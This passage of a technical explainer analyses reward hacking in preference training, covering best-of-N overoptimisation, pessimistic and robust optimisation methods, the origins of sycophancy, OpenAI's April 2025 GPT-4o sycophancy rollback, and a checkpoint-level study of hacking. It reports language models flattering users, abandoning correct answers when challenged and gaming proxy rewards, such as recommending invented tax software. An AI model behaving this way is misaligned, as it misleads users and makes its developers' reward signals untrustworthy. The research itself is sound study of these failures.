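mean score − max over i of (r_i − δπ_i)

where r_i is the score of response i and π_i its probability. The subtracted term is largest when the policy neglects a response with a high score. With scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 and δ = 0.5, DRO gives the first two responses 50% each, while DRRO gives them 70% and 30%.

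Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO gets at least as much true reward as DRO if the reward model ranks every response correctly, but the proof doesn't cover wrong rankings. With the scores from the three-answer example and δ = 0.2, DRO gives C and A equally often, while DRRO gives C 55% of the time because it relies more on the reward model's ranking.

The training algorithm adds a bonus to the scores used by GRPO that favours sampled responses with high scores but low probability. Wang and colleagues also let δ, which sets how much they hedge, grow with the KL divergence, because they assume the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves. They don't penalise the divergence directly.

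They tested the method on a policy with half a billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward and agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold reward as a gain over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
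| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, disagreement subtracted | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

DRO reached a much lower peak than ordinary PPO, which supports the complaint that worst-case scoring gives up real gains. The ensembles also did worse than PPO. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ensembles mitigate hacking, because a method can delay or soften the decline in quality and still have a lower peak.

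DRRO had the highest peak, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Wang and colleagues used the gold reward model to choose the initial size of δ and tune other settings, which a developer would need human judgements to do. The gold and proxy models also belonged to the same family, DeBERTa, so they may have shared some errors. The experiment is stronger evidence that DRO was too cautious in this setting than that DRRO would beat a well-tuned alternative elsewhere.

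### When more candidates make the answer worse

In best-of-N sampling, using fewer candidates is a stronger restraint. It gives the reward model fewer chances to select a response that it overrates, but it may miss the best response.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that true reward inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. Imperfect reward models can still produce different curves. As Wahi notes, the analysis allows for four shapes under different conditions: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement. For instance, a reward model that adds a constant to the true reward gets every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so more candidates never lower the average quality.

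A short calculation shows how the ranking determines the shape. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and let g(u) be the mean true quality at percentile u, where u = 1 is the top. The selected response has density N·u^(N−1), so integration by parts gives the effect of one more candidate:

Q(N+1) − Q(N) = ∫ g′(u) · u^N · (1 − u) du

Q(N) is the mean true quality of the selected response, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. As N grows, the factor u^N puts more weight on the top of the ranking. If true quality rises along the ranking up to some point and then falls, an extra candidate may raise Q(N) at first, but once one lowers it, every further candidate does too.

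| True quality from the bottom to the top of the ranking | Effect of a second candidate | Mean true quality as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Better | Keeps rising |
| Rises, then falls | Better | Rises, then falls |
| Rises, then falls | Worse | Falls from the start |
| Falls, then rises | Worse | Falls, then rises |

In the three-answer example, quality jumps by 0.3 where the ranking passes from B to A, at u = 0.49, and drops by 0.5 where it passes from A to C, at u = 0.98. The change from one more candidate is

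0.153 · 0.49^N − 0.01 · 0.98^N

This is positive while 2^N is below 15.3, so adding a fourth candidate raises the average and adding a fifth lowers it, which is why best-of-N peaked at N = 4 in that example. A reward model can therefore be right about 98% of the responses and still limit useful selection to a few candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues define hedging as deliberately stopping short of maximising the proxy reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting for a selection method's parameter, such as N in best-of-N sampling. In their experiments, hedging reduced reward hacking with little extra computation. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, a selection method that closely approximates the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence without training the policy.

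Any such choice requires information about true quality, which the proxy reward can't provide. Human judgements are most useful for responses near the top of the ranking. In the three-answer example, people judging 100 random responses would see only about two Cs, but they would find the problem much sooner if they judged the highest-scoring responses. The best N can also differ between prompts, so the value that works best on average may be too small for some and too large for others.

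### Choosing N without knowing the curve

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what a developer can guarantee knowing only the reward model's average accuracy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference policy's responses, and let true rewards lie between 0 and R. The target is a good comparison policy π, and C is the average of π/π_ref for that policy, as in the guarantee for χPO.

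Once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall from the target is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √N·ε

The first term is the loss from sampling too few responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected responses is at most √N·ε.

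Setting the two terms to a similar size gives

N ≈ (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

A more accurate reward model therefore justifies more candidates. Ignoring the logarithm, dividing ε by eight multiplies the suggested N by four. The formula leaves out an unknown constant, and a developer usually doesn't know C or ε for a given prompt, so the formula is better for reasoning about N than for calculating it.

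Huang and colleagues prove that, in difficult cases, even with the ideal N, the shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. The best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If the error fell by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-N would improve by a factor of about 100, and the guarantee for the best method by 1,000. Best-of-N matches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the target policy makes no response vastly more likely than the reference policy does.

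The weakness arises because a developer has to raise N to find a rare good response, but a higher N also gives less protection against rare responses with inflated scores.

### Separating the search from the restraint

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N only for the search and a separate setting b for the restraint. It aims to sample responses with probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/b)

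where the threshold c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exact solution when the penalty on movement is a χ²-divergence, the same kind of divergence that χ²-preference optimisation uses during training. The method estimates c from N sampled responses. It then goes through a second set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, (r(y) − c)/b, until one passes.

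The multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas the KL solution's grows exponentially. In the three-answer example, this lets the policy stop giving the mediocre answer B before it gives C much more often. At b = 0.072 the policy gives A about 95.5% of the time and C about 4.5%. Its true quality is then 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best KL penalty and 0.844 for best-of-N. Quality stays above 0.86 from b = 0.01 to b = 0.08, an eightfold range, while the KL penalty achieves this only for λ between about 0.029 and 0.043. The scores are still wrong, though, and at b = 0.001 the policy gives C 42% of the time.

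With a suitable b, the method's shortfall is proportional to √C·ε, which is the best possible rate. For a fixed b, the guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large N. Quality can still decline somewhat as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. A developer can therefore draw more samples without automatically weakening the restraint.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they used a learned reward model to select answers and then checked whether the answers were correct. As N increased, accuracy under best-of-N rose and later fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains. In some other tests, InferenceTimePessimism also reached a higher peak, but this depended on choosing b well.

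The method rejects most samples when b is small, so the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to R/b. Xu and colleagues tried the method in their summarisation tests with 64 samples per prompt, compared with 8,192 in the original work. Its win rate was low, and they left it out of their results because it would probably have done better with more samples.

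## Sycophancy: rewarded by training or left over from before it

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. A chatbot may praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, or withdraw a correct answer because the user objected. It is impossible to tell from the reply alone whether preference training created the habit, strengthened it or failed to remove it. A stronger KL penalty will limit the habit if training rewards flattery, but will help preserve it if the policy flattered people before training.

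There are four main explanations:

- The model already flattered users, and preference training discouraged it too weakly.
- The reward model gives flattering and truthful answers about the same score, so training leaves the habit as it was.
- The reward model scores flattery higher, although the labellers didn't prefer it.
- The labellers preferred flattery, and the reward model learned their preference correctly.

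### What each explanation predicts

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how sycophancy changes with optimisation. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Under the exact solution, the odds of agreeing rather than correcting after training are

p/(1 − p) · m_agree/m_correct

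where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another. The table shows the share of agreeing answers for an invented policy that starts at 20%.

| Score of agreeing answers | Before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
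| 1 point lower | 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |
| The same | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 point higher | 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |

If sycophancy falls as optimisation increases but hasn't disappeared, the policy may have underfitted. If sycophancy stays level, that suggests the reward model neither rewards nor penalises it, and if it rises, that suggests the reward model gives agreement higher scores. The trend can't show whether a rise comes from the reward model's own error or from the labels it was trained on, because the policy responds only to the scores.

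The explanations can also combine, because a biased reward can have a larger effect on a policy that already tended to agree before training. Under weak optimisation, the share p of agreeing answers changes by about p(1 − p)·g/λ, where g is the gap between the mean scores. With the same biased reward, a policy that starts at 20% becomes sycophantic about 16 times as fast as one that starts at 1%.

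Shapira and colleagues point out that the change in the share of agreeing answers can reverse direction as λ falls. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections score far higher on average, and the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 14% at λ = 2. At λ = 0.5 the share is 88%, because training has shifted the model toward the few agreeing answers that score 5.

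### Sycophancy before preference training

The best-known evidence that sycophancy is left over from pretraining comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). In its tests, users described their views on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model then answered a multiple-choice question on the topic. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion, and RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency.

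That flat line is consistent with a neutral reward model, but it could also be an average of opposite changes on different prompts. The starting level varies between model families. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models grew with model size and with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. But Yao and colleagues also cite a rerun of the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models, which had received no such tuning and showed little or no sycophancy.

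Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training. In one test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. In the other, they let the model answer and then objected.

Every base model moved towards the claim in the first test, and a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training hardly changed which sources had more influence. The direction agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons between a base model and its released version. But this is weak evidence of flattery, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

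Objections gave a different result. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three base models mostly kept their correct answers. The fourth stopped answering with a letter, so Yao and colleagues excluded it. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers that had only a small lead in probability.

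However, preference training didn't always cause this. In Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1, the version that gave in most often had received only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, another open family, the rate rose at every stage. A policy can therefore already be sycophantic before preference training, as a result of pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

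The first test also shows why counting changed answers can be misleading. Later training widened the model's lead for its favoured answer by a factor of about 2 to 20. Suppose a base model's correct answer leads by 1 in log-odds and a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards a wrong answer, so the model changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 5 and the shift to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the claim's effect has doubled. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy.

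This may help explain why Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about where sycophancy comes from. They found that base models were generally much less likely to follow misleading hints than models with later training, and they attribute this susceptibility largely to that training. Yao and colleagues accept that later training adds susceptibility, but their measurements show that base models already weigh claims by source.

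### What the labels favour

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. To examine the labels, they then took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs.

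A logistic regression on these features predicted the labellers' choices with 71.3% accuracy on new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%, so the features captured most of what that model had learned to predict. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The labellers also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

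Each feature had a modest effect, changing the probability that labellers would prefer a response by at most about 6 percentage points. But optimisation can magnify a small preference. If labellers choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal correction 56% of the time, the correct Bradley-Terry gap is 0.24 points. At λ = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by 11, which would raise agreement from 20% to 74%. On real prompts, labellers' preference for truthful answers would work against this increase.

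Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, a persuasive one that endorsed the misconception and a helpful one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up, so they probably made mistakes more because they failed to recognise a falsehood than because they enjoyed flattery.

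The researchers used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 samples, which made the flattering answers unusually persuasive. The experiment therefore shows how labellers respond to flattery that is already well optimised, but not how often ordinary labels favour flattery.

Shapira and colleagues work out how such choices bias the reward. If a reward model fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which labellers prefer agreement. This average can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 2% of the time in the rest, where agreement is dangerous. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.02), so weak optimisation would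 make agreement slightly less common.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They haven't tested this. Anthropic's helpfulness data came from crowdworkers who rated replies within their own conversations, so the data would be prone to this problem.

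### What happened under optimisation

Sharma and colleagues next optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. They drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful and kept the one with the highest score. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

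- Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more favourably if the user likes it.
- Answer sycophancy means changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief.
- Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

Best-of-N reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Both measurements used the same reward model, so a reward model doesn't have one fixed effect on sycophancy. The policies, prompts and optimisation methods all differed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

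However, Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed, and that the reward model didn't strongly discourage sycophancy, because otherwise reinforcement learning would have removed it.

To see how much better a reward could do, the researchers added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model gave less weight to flattery, and best-of-N with this "non-sycophantic" version consistently chose less sycophantic responses than with the ordinary one. So the fall in sycophancy under the ordinary reward model didn't prove that its scores were sound. Since the added text changed no parameters, the original fault probably wasn't a lack of capacity to recognise better answers.

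The results on misconceptions are easier to diagnose. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write sycophantic answers and sampled 4,096 for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, no truthful answer appeared about 25% of the time, so even a perfect judge of truth had to choose a sycophantic one. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so in about two-thirds of those cases a truthful answer was available but scored lower. By the score-comparison test from machine translation, the fault in these cases lay in the score rather than the search.

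Shapira and colleagues looked for the same fault in public reward models. For each factual question paired with a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

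They then checked whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selected sycophantic answers more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from. The best-of-N result is the better evidence because it tests the prediction in both directions. It also supports the idea that an unchanged average can hide increases in sycophancy on some prompts and decreases on others.

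Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ·log(m_agree/m_correct)

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the table's last row it would be exactly 1 point at every λ. The penalty returns agreement to its level before training, so it would leave an inherited habit untouched. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that detector's errors.

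### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preferred responses aren't more agreeable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in OLMo 3, an open model family. The researchers asked questions that the models could answer correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

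The DPO data contained no clear examples of such behaviour. Only 11 conversations (0.004% of the data) included a user correcting a fact. According to an AI judge, 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view in the prompt. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. A reward model trained on these preferences should have discouraged sycophancy.

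Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training with the labels reversed produced 0.6%.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the probability that y came from C and y′ from R, rather than the reverse, is

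p_C(y)·p_R(y′) / [p_C(y)·p_R(y′) + p_C(y′)·p_R(y)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

The best-fitting reward therefore favours anything that C writes more often than R does, whether or not it improves a response. If the policy generalises this difference to new conversations, it will also become more like C when users challenge it.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' own rates. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs didn't help, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data. Six other preference methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

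These results cover only multiple-choice questions and policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained by methods that don't use a separate reward model. But they show that a developer can't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy just by finding that the preference pairs don't favour agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended and had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

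OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI explained that GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

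An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while the new signal, user ratings, scores it 1.5 points above. If the primary signal has a weight of 70% and the ratings 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points lower overall, and training makes flattery rarer. With equal weights, it scores 0.25 points higher, and training makes flattery more common. The balance between objectives can matter more than the quality of any one signal, as with helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

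This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or compares versions trained with and without the user ratings, so outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of its offline evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

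The A/B tests were a poor check on sycophancy because they measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, the reward and the test results will both rise. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of that feedback. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

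### Whether it counts as reward hacking

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving their responses, which is close to the definition of reward hacking. Shapira and colleagues instead regard sycophancy as a feature of the preferences people express, not a failure of reward modelling. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that scores it highly is reflecting their preferences accurately.

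The disagreement is partly about what true quality means. If it means whatever raters choose, a policy that flatters them has improved, so its flattery isn't reward hacking. If it means what the developers want, flattery can be reward hacking even when every label accurately records a rater's choice. The second meaning makes more sense for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. Under either meaning, sycophancy that was present before training on the reward model and didn't increase during it isn't reward hacking.

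Agreement doesn't always lower quality, though, because users are sometimes right to object, and a grieving user may need sympathy more than correction. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) write that researchers struggle to separate sycophancy from related problems and haven't tested whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Claims of reward hacking are therefore safest when the flattering answer is factually wrong.

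The remedy for a reward model that scores flattery above a truthful answer depends on what the labellers prefer. If they prefer the truthful answer, more comparisons or a larger reward model should help. If they also prefer flattery, better training makes the reward model reproduce their bias more accurately, so the developer needs different evidence, such as judgements from experts who can check facts.

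Combining labellers' votes helps only in some cases. If each of five labellers has an independent 30% chance of preferring the flattering answer, a majority will choose it 16% of the time. At 60% each, a majority will choose it 68% of the time, so voting makes the bias worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can also push labellers towards the same errors. Their labels will then agree, and a quality check based on agreement will accept them.

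## A 2026 study that classifies failures checkpoint by checkpoint

Reward hacking, like sycophancy, can rise on some prompts and fall on others while the average stays level. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) therefore followed individual prompts through training. Each policy answered the same prompts at several checkpoints, and Abahana classified each prompt's transition from one checkpoint to the next by whether the proxy reward and an AI judge's score had risen or fallen.

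### Six classes of transition

| Class | Proxy reward | Main judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Optimisation collapse | Falls | Falls |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises |
| Conservative stagnation | No change | No change |

In the sixth class, evaluator gaming, two judges' scores move in opposite directions. A transition can have this label as well as one of the others. If only the proxy reward or only the main judge's score moves, the transition fits none of the classes in the table, and Abahana calls it mixed or ambiguous.

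Conservative stagnation is the failure type closest to underfitting. If a large λ holds a policy close to the reference policy, the policy may keep giving the same replies, and neither score will change.

Proxy under-alignment is a similar-sounding but different problem in which the judge rates the new reply higher while the reward model rates it lower. This suggests an error in the reward model, so optimising harder against its scores could undo the improvement.

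An underfit policy can also be classified as stable alignment, because the classifier doesn't use the size of each change. In the three-answer example, the policy trained at λ = 1 underfits badly, but its proxy reward and true quality both rise slightly, so the change would count as stable alignment.

### What happened to the prompts

The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model tiny by current standards. Abahana trained them with PPO at several KL penalty weights and tracked 64 prompts from Anthropic's public preference data. A Claude model was the main judge and an OpenAI model was the second. Each gave every reply a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10. Models trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning served as references. The table shows the distribution of the 1,920 prompt-level transitions.

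| Training | Stable alignment | Reward hacking | Collapse | Under-alignment | Stagnation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | 26 | 37 | 27 | 30 | 10 | 126 |
| PPO, λ = 0, weak uncertainty penalty | 27 | 29 | 21 | 28 | 27 | 124 |
| PPO, λ = 0, strong uncertainty penalty | 19 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 10 | 144 |
| PPO, λ = 0.001 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 19 | 72 | 116 |
| PPO, λ = 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 99 | 22 |
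| PPO, λ = 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 67 | 50 |
| PPO, λ = 0.03 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 48 |
| DPO and supervised references | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 418 | 94 |

With neither penalty, 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%) were reward hacking. At λ = 0.005, only 1 of 128 was, and 99 were stagnation.

One case of hacking came from a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty. Its reply about tax software named H&R Block and TurboTax, which are real, at one checkpoint and recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax" at the next. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

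### What averages hide

Abahana also classified each transition by its average scores over all prompts. Individual prompts showed reward hacking in 7 of the 12 settings, but in 3 of those 7 the averages never did. One of those three settings had only a single case of prompt-level hacking.

Opposite changes on different prompts can offset each other in the average. Suppose the proxy reward rises on two prompts, the judge's score rises by 3 on one and falls by 2 on the other, and nothing else changes. Both averages rise, so the transition counts as stable alignment even though one prompt shows reward hacking. In the run with neither penalty, the averages between steps 600 and 1,000 showed proxy under-alignment, while 12 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking.

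Averages can also indicate reward hacking when it occurs on very few prompts. At λ = 0.005, one of the two checkpoint transitions counted as reward hacking by its averages, although only one of the 128 prompt-level transitions did. Abahana counted any change above 0.00000001, so a tiny shift in an average was enough. With a minimum change of 0.1, no checkpoint transition counted as hacking, but 105 of the 127 prompt-level cases remained.

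Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts showed hacking repeatedly, and concludes that failures concentrate on particular prompts. But if hacking had occurred at random across prompts, at the rate seen in each setting, about 39 would have shown it at least twice. The data therefore don't show that certain prompts are especially prone to hacking, only that a policy can hack the reward on some prompts while its replies to others don't change.

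### How much could be chance

In the run with neither penalty, both scores moved in 120 transitions, split 26, 37, 27 and 30 between the four possible combinations of rise and fall. If each score had risen or fallen at random, we would expect 30 of each, and a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The counts don't show that training favoured hacking over the other outcomes. They suggest that a rise in this proxy reward was a poor guide to quality, since the judge's score fell in 37 of the 63 cases where the proxy rose.

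The judges' scores are also noisy, and the reference models give a rough measure of that noise. Across their 512 transitions, both scores never changed together, and exactly one changed in 94. Most likely, these models weren't training between evaluations and gave identical replies, so only the judge's score varied. If so, the main judge changed its score for an unchanged reply about 18% of the time. Noise at this rate probably doesn't explain all 37 cases of hacking, since it would create about 11 false cases if the proxy reward rose in half of the 246 transitions where at least one score changed.

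The evaluator gaming label may also reflect noise. Based on average scores, 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions received the label, including 4 of the 8 transitions for the reference models. Even if the replies did not change, two judges' average scores would move in opposite directions about half the time by chance. At the prompt level, only 75 of 1,920 transitions received the label.

Larger models can fluctuate too. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that results on individual examples often flip between checkpoints, and proposed combining several adjacent checkpoints to stabilize them. A drop that persists over several checkpoints is better evidence of hacking than a drop at only one.

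### The uncertainty penalty and the KL penalty

Uncertainty-penalised PPO lowers the reward for responses whose scores the reward model is unsure of. Abahana estimated this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same reply several times with random parts of the reward model switched off. If u is the standard deviation of those scores, the policy receives

(r − w·u)/T

where w sets the strength of the penalty and T is a fixed scaling constant. The related method in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model to output a spread as well as a score. Abahana used only four scores per reply, and a standard deviation estimated from four values is typically wrong by about 40%. Like an ensemble, the method also can't detect an error that every version of the reward model makes.

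Reward hacking fell from 14.5% of transitions to 11.3% at w = 0.1 and 10.9% at w = 0.5. The 95% intervals for the change are −9.0 to +2.7 percentage points at w = 0.1 and −9.4 to +2.3 at w = 0.5. Both include zero, so the penalty may have had no benefit.

When both scores changed, the proxy reward rose 63 times without the uncertainty penalty and 47 times at w = 0.5. The judge's score fell in about 60% of those cases in both runs. The stronger penalty may therefore have made rises in proxy reward less common without making the judge's score more likely to rise with them.

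A larger KL penalty (λ) should reduce hacking, but hacking was more common at λ = 0.03 (9.4%) than at 0.005 (0.8%). Stagnation was also much less common at 0.03, so the replies changed more under the larger penalty. Something other than λ may have differed between the runs. Abahana analysed stored results and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, and some intervals between checkpoints were four times as long as others. These runs therefore can't establish the effect of λ.

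### What it means when nothing moves

Because the threshold for movement is so small, stagnation almost always means that the policy gave exactly the same reply. At λ = 0.005, many of the mixed transitions were probably unchanged replies too. Mixed transitions made up 22 of the 121 stagnant or mixed transitions (18%), which matches the judge noise in the reference models.

An unchanged reply may mean that the policy has underfitted, or that it has already learned what it can from the reward model. The policy may also still be improving. The many identical scores suggest that the evaluation always takes the most probable next token. If so, a better reply can become steadily more likely during training but not appear until it is more likely than the old one.

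A coarse judge can also make a policy look stagnant, especially if the developer ignores small changes in proxy reward. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, and on a 10-point scale Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in 27% of pairs. The bunching may matter less for GPT-2-sized policies, whose replies are often poor.

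A few extra measurements would help separate these explanations:

- **The text and its probability.** The developer can check whether the reply changed, and track the probabilities of a fixed set of good and bad replies. If those are still shifting, the policy is still learning.
- **A finer judgement.** If the text changed but the judge's score didn't, the developer can compare the old and new replies side by side. Girrbach and colleagues also recommend averaging the possible scores by the probability the judge gives each. A judge split 60–40 between 7 and 8 then gives 7.4, and a shift to 45–55 gives 7.55.
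- **Other replies from the same policy.** The best-of-N check described earlier, applied to the current policy, can help tell underfitting from a reward model that has little more to teach.
- **A smaller λ.** If training resumes from the same checkpoint with a smaller λ, and proxy reward and judged quality both rise, the penalty was holding the policy back.

Repeated judgements help with noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, is the default for Abahana's second judge and disagreed with its own majority verdict 13.3% of the time. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. The study covered only 29 tasks, with answers deliberately close in quality, so easier comparisons may need fewer trials. Repetition can't remove a consistent bias,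 though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeated essay scores were precise but wrong in a direction specific to each judge.

### Predicting hacking before it happens

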